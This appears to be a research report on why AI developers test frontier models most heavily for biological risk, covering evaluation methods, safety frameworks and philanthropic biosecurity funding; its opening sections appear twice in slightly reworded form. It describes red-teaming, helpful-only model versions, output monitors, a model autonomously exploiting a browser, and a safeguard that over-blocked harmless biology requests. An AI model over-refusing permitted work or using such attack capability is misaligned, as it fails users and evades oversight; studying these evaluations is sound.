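# Biosecurity funders and experts, and why AI models are tested so heavily for biological risk

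## What does it mean to say that biology comes first in AI risk testing?

Developers, the companies that build advanced general-purpose AI models, test each major model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They check whether it can help with weapons, hack, speed up AI research or slip out of human control. Since 2023 biology has had an unusually large share of this effort, and people disagree about why. Some think biology is where the worst harm lies. Others think a fairly small set of philanthropic funders and biosecurity experts, already worried about engineered pandemics, supplied the money, people and scenarios. Both sides assume that biology comes first, which is still true in some senses but not in others.

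### What happens before a release

Testing begins while a model is still in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes testing snapshots from training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, since refusals can hide how much a model knows. Staff run dangerous-capability evaluations on these versions, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework, a public policy on catastrophic risks. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds protections, such as training the model to refuse, running automatic monitors that block answers, and reserving some abilities for vetted users. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides.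 Developers publish the results in a system card, a technical report that accompanies the release.

Part of the work is red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for harmful abilities or outputs. The term is older than AI. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) borrows a definition from security studies, where red-teamers simulate an adversary's decisions in order to improve the defence.

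In biology, testers mostly want to know about uplift, the extra success a person has at a task with an AI model compared with using other resources such as the internet. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 25 out of 100 complete it with a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model can do very well on a biology exam and still give little uplift, perhaps because the same facts are easy to find online, or because the hard part is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Ackerman and colleagues complain that existing biology tests measure almost exclusively whether answers are right and neglect uplift.

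Each test is based on a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and what currently stops them. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known kind of weapon. CB-2 covers a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new kind and would ordinarily have to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists. A model reaches the CB-2 threshold if it can replace that specialist. OpenAI makes much the same distinction between its High and Critical levels.

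Policy documents often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category, CBRN. Biosecurity is a narrower term for work to prevent, detect and respond to harmful biological events, especially deliberate or accidental releases of pathogens. The CBRN label can mislead because most of the testing under it is biological. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because the potential harm is more severe, and that it uses the biological results to represent both.

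### Counting the tests

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how a score turns into a decision. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. When SecureBio gave questions of this kind to 36 virologists, they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% if each refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI runs four tests of practical laboratory knowledge for its High level, and Astra passed the threshold on three of them when refusals counted as successes. The company therefore treats the model as High, but says laboratory studies with real people might change that classification.

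The table counts tests like this one in three reports from 2026: the two system cards above and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a small coding model whose weights anyone can download. "Named tests" are automated tests that a developer reports as its own, even if someone else wrote them. "Outside evaluators" are organisations that examined the model's abilities themselves or ran an exercise with it.

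| Developer | Domain | Named tests | Outside evaluators | Exercises with human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | 10 (2 on the way out) | SecureBio | No new trial; earlier laboratory studies |
| | Cyber | 6 | Irregular | None |
| | AI self-improvement | 5 | None | None |
| Anthropic | Biology and chemistry | 5 | Frontier Design Group | 2 |
| | Cyber | 4 | None listed for capabilities | None listed |
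| | Autonomy | 1, plus trend measures | METR | None listed |
| Meta | Biology and chemistry | 8 | None | None |
| | Cyber | 4 | None | None |

Biology leads in every report, and the totals are 23 tests against 14 for cyber. I would not lean hard on the exact ratio.

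## What does it mean to say that biology comes first in AI risk testing?

Developers, the companies that build advanced general-purpose AI models, test each major model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They check whether it could help with weapons, hack, speed up AI research or escape human control. Since 2023, biology has received an unusually large share of this effort, and people disagree about why. One view is that biology is where the worst harm lies. Another is that a fairly small set of philanthropic funders and biosecurity experts, already worried about engineered pandemics, supplied the money, people and scenarios. Both views assume that biology comes first, which is true in some senses but no longer true in others.

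### What happens before a release

Testing begins while a model is still in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes taking snapshots during training and testing a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, since refusals can hide how much a model knows. Staff put these versions through dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework, a public policy on catastrophic risks. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds protections, such as training the model to refuse, running automatic monitors that block answers, and reserving some abilities for vetted users. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership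 decides. Developers publish the results in a system card, a technical report released with the model.

Part of the work is red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for harmful abilities or outputs. The term is older than today's AI models. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) borrows a definition from security studies, where red-teamers simulate an adversary's decisions to improve the defence.

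In biology, testers mostly want to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 25% complete it with a model. The uplift would be 15 percentage points. A model can do very well on a biology exam and still give little uplift, perhaps because the same facts are easy to find online, or because the hard part is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Ackerman and colleagues complain that existing biology tests measure almost exclusively whether answers are right and neglect uplift.

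Each test is based on a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and what currently stops them. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known kind of weapon. CB-2 covers a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new kind and would normally have to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists. A model reaches the CB-2 threshold if it can substitute for that specialist. OpenAI makes a similar distinction and calls its two levels High and Critical.

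Policy documents often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. Biosecurity is narrower, covering work to prevent, detect and respond to harmful biological events, especially deliberate or accidental releases of pathogens. The CBRN label can mislead because most of the testing under it is biological. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because the potential harm is more severe, and uses the biological results to represent both.

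### Counting the tests

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how scores inform its decisions. The test has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited for comparison averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI uses four tests of practical laboratory knowledge for its High level, and Astra passed the line on three of them when refusals counted as successes. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treats Astra as High, but it says laboratory studies of uplift might change that conclusion.

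The table counts tests like this one in three reports from 2026: the two system cards above and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a small coding model whose weights anyone can download. "Named tests" are the automated tests that a developer reports as its own, whoever wrote them. Among the outside evaluators, Irregular is a security lab specialising in AI, METR is a research group that studies how much models can do on their own, and Frontier Design Group is a firm that also worked on the benchmark by Ackerman and colleagues.

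| Developer | Domain | Named tests | Outside evaluators of capabilities | Human trials and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | 10 (2 on the way out) | SecureBio | Earlier laboratory studies only |
| | Cyber | 6 | Irregular | None |
| | AI self-improvement | 5 | None | None |
| Anthropic | Biology and chemistry | 5 | Frontier Design Group, expert panels | 2 |
| | Cyber | 4 | None listed | None listed |
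| | Autonomy | 1, plus trend measures | METR | None listed |
| Meta | Biology and chemistry | 8 | None | None |
| | Cyber | 4 | None | None |

Biology leads cyber in every report, and the totals are 23 tests against 14. The exact ratio deserves little weight, though, because tests vary so much in size and in what they require. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions. One of its cyber tests, ExploitGym, has 869 challenges, and the model passes a challenge only by producing a working attack. The count also excludes tests run by outside evaluators. SecureBio ran seven capability tests on Astra, one of which overlaps with OpenAI's own, and Irregular used three suites of hacking challenges. OpenAI's security staff also supervised two long attacks on real software. With all of these added, biology still leads at OpenAI, by 17 to 11.

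Tests for biological risk differ from tests for other risks more in kind than in number. Anthropic had panels of specialists work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped. A score of 0 meant it was no better than a textbook or a simple web search, and 4 meant it was comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model could save an expert meaningful time. In the other exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

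Cyber testing needs such exercises less, because a model can carry out the attack itself. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, and barred its experts from offering hints. After 29 hours the model could break into a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it could break into the official release. Nobody could responsibly run the biological equivalent from start to finish, so testers need several stand-ins for parts of the process. How well these track real danger is disputed. The need for several tests probably explains some of biology's lead in the count.

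The pattern looks stable. OpenAI's four High-level biology tests already appear in its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2. Anthropic released a successor to Fable and Mythos 5.1 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the successor's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) again covers biological threats, METR's findings and cyber, in that order.

### What the frameworks and governments cover

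Developers test for the risks listed in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that they tend to concentrate on predefined categories, such as CBRN and offensive hacking. Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. This makes it fairly easy for dangers on the early lists to stay there and harder for others to be added.

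Law now reinforces this. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework, and that California requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Biology is near the top of the frameworks behind the table. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories, listing biological and chemical capabilities first, ahead of cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Meta assesses two catastrophic domains, cyber and chemical-biological. Anthropic favours biology more strongly. Its system card covers chemical and biological weapons, along with the dangers of autonomous AI, in the chapter on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risk, and puts cyber in a separate chapter. Anthropic's *Risk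 Report* (August 2026) also includes a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

The US and UK governments list biological risks alongside cyber risks, and neither list makes biology the main subject. When the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it told the new body to focus on demonstrable risks, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud among its concerns. The UK institute's published contribution to the Astra card examined whether people can still follow the model's reasoning well enough to monitor it, and did not cover weapons or hacking.

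### First, most or most decisive

"Biology comes first" could mean that developers tested for biological risk earliest, that they test for it most, or that the results of those tests most influence what they release and with which safeguards.

OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 for both biological and cyber risks before releasing it in March 2023, and the voluntary commitments that leading developers made at the White House that July mentioned both, so biology has no clear head start in the earliest tests. It was, however, the first domain in which OpenAI judged that a model had reached the High level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned about biological weapons in June 2025, rated ChatGPT Agent High in July, and warned only in December that cyber would probably reach that level too. OpenAI switched on the biological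 safeguards for ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, while conceding that it had no definitive evidence of the danger.

Biology is still ahead in the amount of testing, based on the count. Cyber has narrowed the gap in effort, and may have closed it if we measure effort by task difficulty.

Biology no longer comes first in decisions about release. Scores on one set of hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for a coding model that November, according to Axios. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of another Anthropic *System Card* (2026), to a defensive cybersecurity programme with a limited number of partners. By July OpenAI was treating all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level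 in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. In biology Astra stayed at High, below the company's warning line on all four current tests for Critical.

At OpenAI, cyber has overtaken biology as the domain that most shapes a release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily slowed development while it strengthened protections around Astra and similar models. No biology result has had that effect on Astra. The analyst firm Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict their most cyber-capable versions to vetted users.

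Biology and cybersecurity are closer to equal in priority at Anthropic. Biology safeguards still limit much of what ordinary users can do with its models. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%, because too many had been harmless, but kept blocking dual-use work, which is research that could serve both medicine and weapons. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credited the company's cybersecurity and biology safeguards together for making general release possible.

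This report therefore needs to explain why biology was the first domain to trigger OpenAI's stronger safeguards, on thin evidence, and why it still has the most tests and nearly all the exercises with human participants, even though models have now shown more alarming abilities in hacking.

One proposed explanation starts with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the work that does the most good per dollar or hour. Many of its members have long ranked engineered pandemics and advanced AI among the most serious threats to humanity's future. The movement's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has paid for work on biosecurity and AI safety, including some of the biology tests that developers now use. Did developers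 put biology first because of that money and the people it supported, or would they have done so anyway?

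## How did Open Philanthropy become the main private funder of biosecurity?

Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity when the foundations that used to fund it had mostly left the field. The US government was spending billions of dollars a year on biosecurity, but little money reached people outside government who studied worst-case scenarios and argued about policy, so a new funder could become their main supporter with a few million dollars a year.

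### The foundations that left

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York charity best known for supporting science, opened a biosecurity programme in 2000, the year before the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. It reports spending $44.1 million before closing the programme in 2010, including grants for public preparedness campaigns, police training through Interpol, and a US National Academies report on biotechnology research that terrorists might misuse. Sloan also funded a think tank at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

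Over the same decade, US spending on biodefence, the government-funded part of biosecurity that deals with biological attack, rose more than twentyfold. Sloan claims some of the credit, but the 2001 anthrax letters surely contributed more to the increase.

Carnegie Corporation of New York, the foundation that Andrew Carnegie set up, spent less. Its *Crafting Strategies to Control Biological Weapons* (2009) puts the total at just over $11.5 million in nearly a decade. Its first grants, in 2000, supported efforts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons. The United States refused to back the inspection plan in 2001, so Carnegie turned to teaching biologists how others might misuse their research and introducing them to security specialists. By early 2009 it was winding the programme down.

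The MacArthur Foundation's contribution is easy to overstate because its $50 million initiative covered all weapons of mass destruction. *MacArthur Launches $50 Million Science, Technology and Security Initiative* (2003) announced the six-year effort, and many of the grants it lists concern nuclear weapons, missiles or space. Harvard and the University of Sussex received $325,000 each for a joint programme on chemical and biological weapons, and a few other grants included some biology.

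Paula Olsiewski, who had directed Sloan's biosecurity work, gave two reasons that help explain why these funders left, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013). Sloan usually funds a subject for about ten years and then moves on, so its exit did not reflect a judgment about the field. She also thought that political interest follows attacks, and that when several years pass without one, voters stop pressing for protection and budgets shrink. Her account does not explain every exit, and Sloan did not drop the subject entirely. It went on to fund work on synthetic biology, including research that someone could misuse.

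Sloan spent an average of about $4.4 million a year over the decade and Carnegie a little over $1 million, so private funding for the field was small even at its height.

### Four conversations

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was then looking for new causes with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The two organisations created what became Open Philanthropy. Alexander Berger, who later became Open Philanthropy's chief executive, was one of Olsiewski's interviewers.

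The interview was part of a "shallow investigation", a quick look at a cause to decide whether it deserves more study. The 2014 write-up, Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, relies mainly on conversations with four people: Olsiewski; Jennifer Olsen, who managed pandemic work at the Skoll Global Threats Fund; Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious-disease policy centre at the University of Minnesota; and Tom Inglesby, who led the Pittsburgh centre that Sloan had funded. Olsiewski had described Pittsburgh as a key grantee and had suggested talking to Inglesby and Osterholm. GiveWell spoke to both within three months.

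The investigators found that public spending was large, citing an estimate that the US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biodefence in 2012. Only $478 million of that, under a tenth, went to programmes devoted exclusively to biodefence. The rest went to programmes that also served other purposes, such as general medical research or disaster preparedness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received about $1.3 billion, mostly for preparedness, and the National Institutes of Health received about the same amount, mostly for research.

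Private money was scarce by comparison. The investigators knew of only one philanthropic funder with a dedicated biosecurity programme, Skoll, which appeared to have spent about $1.5 million in 2011. They also knew that the Gates Foundation had supported relevant work and that the Rockefeller Foundation had run a $21 million programme on disease surveillance networks from 2008 to 2011.

The investigators therefore concluded that a new donor would probably do best by funding research and advocacy. A foundation could add little to a multibillion-dollar public budget, but it might persuade officials to spend that budget better. The investigators also listed other possibilities, including new vaccines, larger stockpiles and better disease surveillance, and admitted they had no strong sense of what worked.

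They called the exercise "rather cursory" and had found no systematic estimates of how large the risks were. They guessed that natural pandemics were the biggest current threat and that biotechnology might create greater ones later. The possibility of a global catastrophe had drawn them to the subject, and they listed its likelihood among the questions still to answer.

All four interviewees worked in the field or funded it, so the investigators were unlikely to hear a strong case for spending the money elsewhere, though these were probably the right people to call first. It may matter more that advice to fund policy research and advocacy suited organisations such as Inglesby's, which did that work and needed donors.

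### Three early grants

In 2015, Good Ventures made one of the first grants, giving $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. Former senator Joe Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge led this bipartisan group, which held four meetings with experts and planned to recommend changes to US law and policy.

Open Philanthropy said it stepped in because the panel was short of money. The panel expected to spend about $570,000, but by February 2015 it had raised only about $125,000 and had delayed its third meeting. All its early funding had come from the biodefence industry, which has an interest in larger biodefence budgets. The grant covered just over half of the expected cost, and Open Philanthropy guessed that without it the panel would have cancelled its last two meetings.

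The grant was also useful to Open Philanthropy, which had already ranked biosecurity among its highest priorities but had not yet hired a specialist to run the programme. The meetings brought together many of the field's leading figures, and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff attended three of them. The grant helped Open Philanthropy see which policies a varied group of experts would favour and find more projects to support.

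In January 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $16 million over three years for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Inglesby led. It was then the funder's largest grant in biosecurity. In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), Open Philanthropy described the centre as the leading US think tank in the field and said the money should help fill two gaps. Few people did independent policy research on biosecurity of any kind, and hardly anyone worked on global catastrophic biological risk, the risk of a biological event large enough to overwhelm governments and societies worldwide.

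Inglesby, one of the four people GiveWell had consulted in 2013, ran the organisation that received the largest early grant. The choice was reasonable, since more than three years had passed, a programme officer had spoken to other experts, and the centre had trained people who went on to government posts. Still, Inglesby had helped shape the funder's initial understanding of the field, and Sloan's former programme director had recommended talking to him. Open Philanthropy entered biosecurity largely through people and institutions that Sloan had already backed.

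The other large recipient in 2017 was the Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. Former senator Sam Nunn and media entrepreneur Ted Turner founded it in 2001. Nunn had also been a Carnegie trustee and pressed that foundation to take up biological weapons.

Open Philanthropy gave NTI's biosecurity programme $6 million over three years. It cited NTI's record in nuclear security and access to foreign governments, and its own confidence in Elizabeth Cameron, the programme's new head, who had worked on biodefence at the White House. The planned projects included biosecurity work in China and international norms for research that could be used for good or harm. Open Philanthropy expected other donors to fund particular projects, but thought the programme was unlikely to find much general support elsewhere.

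NTI later announced another $1.9 million for work on global catastrophic biological risks, and said that Jaime Yassif would join as a senior fellow to carry it out. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $8 million in 2020 and $7.8 million in 2023, bringing its four grants to NTI since 2017 to almost $24 million. Yassif had been the Open Philanthropy programme officer behind the 2017 grants to both NTI and Johns Hopkins. Specialists often move between funders and grantees in a field this small, which makes it harder to treat the opinions of a funder and its grantee as independent evidence.

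None of the three organisations owed its existence to effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged each time that the organisation did not fully share its priorities. It thought the study panel cared more about defending the United States than about the world as a whole, and cared less than it did about the most extreme risks. It noted that Johns Hopkins had given global catastrophes a lower priority than it did, and it expected only "moderate" engagement with them from NTI. This is evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy simply created a set of experts who agreed with it. It also shows that the funder hoped to get established experts to work more on the worst cases, and was willing to fund much of their ordinary work too. At Johns Hopkins, the plan was to spend about a third of the centre's money and staff time on global catastrophic risks and two-thirds on general health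 security.

### Why a small sum goes far

The Johns Hopkins grant came to about $5.3 million a year, which was as large as the centre's existing budget. It was also about as much as Sloan and Carnegie together had spent each year on the whole field, and roughly a thousandth of what the US government spent on civilian biodefence in 2012.

Open Philanthropy estimated that the centre's annual budget would rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million. On those figures, Open Philanthropy would supply about two-thirds of the centre's income. The budget would grow by much less than the grant because part of the grant would replace other funding. About $1.3 million a year would make up for support the centre lost when it left Pittsburgh. Another $1.5 million a year would pay for researchers' time so that they could drop projects they considered less important. Most of the rest would pay for direct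 project costs and new staff, including a communications director.

Government money is a poor substitute for this kind of support, even when there is a thousand times more of it. Most of it goes to laboratories, health agencies and supplies of medicine, and think tanks usually receive it as contracts for particular pieces of work. Open Philanthropy thought the centre's dependence on federal grants and contracts took up its leaders' time, limited its freedom to choose subjects and made it less candid about policy. A mostly unrestricted grant let the staff decide what to study, respond to new issues, and spend time talking to officials and journalists.

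A few dozen such salaries can matter a great deal in policy research, which produces reports, exercises, advice and credible advisers, all at little cost compared with a vaccine or a stockpile. When a new question arises, such as whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, officials and companies are likely to turn to people who have been working on something similar. A funder that has kept those people employed has some influence over the answer, even if it never tells them what to think.

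A centre that receives two-thirds of its budget from a single foundation still depends on that foundation, which complicates the argument about independence. Open Philanthropy also said it would give "ongoing input" on which projects to prioritise. The size of the grant doesn't show whether this changed the centre's research.

### Growth since 2024

For several years Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme funded a fairly stable group of organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists grants from around 2024, including $6.5 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security institute, and $5.1 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It also lists $4 million for SecureBio, the source of OpenAI's virology questions.

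The programme has since grown quickly. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published around September.

| Year | Biosecurity | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $65 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | Over $150 million so far | Over $1 billion expected for the full year |

The AI column covers technical safety research, security and efforts to bring more people into the field. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to that work, more than twice its biosecurity total for the year to date.

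These totals are hard to reconcile with the funder's lifetime total. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than $260 million across more than 140 grants since the programme began. The three amounts in the table add up to at least $245 million, which leaves too little for the years before 2024, when Johns Hopkins and NTI alone received tens of millions. The lifetime total is probably out of date or counts payments differently.

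AI is a major reason for the expansion. Coefficient Giving's leaders think that AI systems able to transform the economy and society may arrive within a few years. They also expect new donors to enter both fields soon, so they want organisations ready to use the money. One reason Coefficient Giving gave for inviting biosecurity proposals in spring 2026 was that AI could make novel biological weapons easier to pursue.

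The grants of 2025 and 2026 came too late to explain why OpenAI tested GPT-4 for biological risks before March 2023. If philanthropic money helped put biology first in AI testing, its early influence came through the much smaller grants of the previous eight years and the people they supported.

The larger sums give a few people a lot of say over what happens next. The biosecurity fund lists a team of eleven, including operations staff. Coefficient Giving has changed its rules to speed up its work on AI and biosecurity, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. That may well be sensible if time is short, but it also leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake that is widely shared within a small team.

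### The other funders

Several smaller funders share Open Philanthropy's interest in extreme biological risks. Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* reports that the group, which advises entrepreneurs on giving away their money, contributed $3 million to launch an international organisation for biosecurity and laboratory safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, probably gives biosecurity a couple of million dollars a year. Sentinel Bio, a specialist funder, grew out of the biosecurity programme at Effective Giving, an adviser to wealthy donors. The programme was giving roughly $10 million a year before that change. Longview Philanthropy also advises wealthy donors and covers biosecurity alongside AI and nuclear weapons.

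The FTX Future Fund at first looked as if it would rival Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched it in February 2022 and named pandemic prevention among its main interests. It closed that November, when FTX collapsed. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, the failure of FTX's charities and the withdrawal of other funders took millions of dollars out of the field. Open Philanthropy's share of the remaining funding must have risen as a result, without any decision on its part.

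The field is also less varied than the number of funders suggests. Christian Ruhl wrote the Founders Pledge report while leading Founders Pledge's work on global catastrophes. According to his biography there, he later joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team and continued to manage the Founders Pledge fund. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, was one of the report's two outside reviewers. A project that one of these funders turns down can still apply to another, but some of the same people may assess it, and the reasoning may be much the same.

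Funders outside this circle have recently begun to contribute. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a long-established California charity, awarded $3.4 million to researchers at the University of Virginia to study how well AI test scores predict real laboratory ability (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, 2026). Their findings could help settle one of the main disputes about biology testing.

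AI companies and their affiliates also fund biosecurity. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports an OpenAI grant to NTI for an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI. OpenAI has also said that its nonprofit foundation will fund biosecurity as part of a programme on resilience to AI. These donors pose a different problem, because a developer has a direct stake in how dangerous its products appear.

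### Is "main private funder" accurate?

Whether Open Philanthropy is the main private funder depends on what counts as biosecurity. The Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, each spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on vaccines, infectious disease research and systems for spotting outbreaks, all of which help against pandemics, including deliberate ones. If that spending counts, Open Philanthropy was a middling private funder in 2024, giving roughly a tenth as much as either. It has grown since then and narrowed the gap, but it still gives less than they do.

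The description fits much better if biosecurity means work aimed specifically at global catastrophes, or policy research on biological weapons and risky experiments. The big health funders mostly don't fund this work, and Open Philanthropy has almost certainly been its largest private donor for years. It probably supplied more than half the philanthropic money, though nobody has defined the field precisely enough to be sure.

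Founders Pledge argues for the narrow definition. It estimates that less than 2% of government spending on health security is relevant to preventing catastrophic or extinction-level events. A former senior US official told its researchers that such work would not get funded at all without philanthropists. But Founders Pledge was trying to persuade donors, and the 2% figure depends heavily on what counts as relevant. In explaining its Johns Hopkins grant, Open Philanthropy argued that disease surveillance, the distribution of medicines and emergency medical teams are needed for both ordinary outbreaks and global catastrophes, and that stopping an epidemic early is an important way to prevent a catastrophe. By that reasoning, much more than 2% of public spending is relevant. The low figure is more convincing as an estimate of how much governments spend with the very worst cases in mind.

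The narrow definition is the useful one for AI testing, because vaccine trials and clinics are of little help in designing a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The relevant expertise is in government biodefence programmes, their contractors and the policy organisations that Open Philanthropy supports.

Governments could still quickly change the balance of biosecurity funding. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government is putting £100 million into a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, several times what Open Philanthropy gave to the whole field in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to their models rather than cash.

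## Why did the same community worry about both engineered pandemics and AI?

Effective altruists compare problems as different as malaria, factory farming and nuclear war when deciding where to donate or what career to pursue. They usually judge a problem by its scale (how much harm it could do), its neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it) and its tractability (how much difference extra work would make). Engineered pandemics and advanced AI both ranked near the top years before chatbots could answer questions about virology, and the same people often studied and funded both.

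### How the two risks reached the top

In 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked possible global catastrophes by much the same standards, and biosecurity came first. The staff considered it the most threatening risk on their list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". They put AI in a second group with geoengineering and solar storms that can damage power grids, partly for practical reasons. Biosecurity was a big field, and a full-time specialist could find plenty to fund. Few people worked on AI risk, and Elon Musk had just promised $10 million for it, so the staff were unsure what would be left to pay for. They had sent two people to a conference on AI risk, and took the open letter that followed as evidence that mainstream experts thought the danger worth studying.

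In *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours considers work on the worst biological disasters neglected, despite US biodefence spending of $27 billion in 2026. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs a biosecurity programme with Coefficient Giving's support, cites a count of fewer than 200 people worldwide working full-time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. 80,000 Hours considers biological catastrophe somewhat less pressing than AI. It thinks that AI is more likely to end humanity and is even more neglected, but that biosecurity has a longer-established profession and more agreement about what to do.

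These rankings depend mostly on scale, particularly for people who give extra weight to disasters that could end or permanently cripple civilisation. Such a disaster would kill the people alive at the time and also prevent every later generation from existing. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) applied this reasoning to biology and concluded that slightly reducing a small chance of human extinction could buy more healthy life per dollar than ordinary biosecurity work, especially if future lives count. 80,000 Hours points out that people who care only about the present can still support much of the same work, since a very large pandemic would also be terrible for people alive today.

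Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a definition of global catastrophic biological risk in 2017, the year of the centre's first large grant from Open Philanthropy. *For the Good of the Globe*, a later paper on the moral duties of states, quotes the definition's central phrase, a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that national and international governments and the private sector together could not control. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, though Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely set the threshold at 100 million. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023), Yassif, Korol and Kane of the Nuclear Threat Initiative ask whether an event could severely damage civilisation and perhaps threaten its long-term survival. That test is closer to how effective altruists think.

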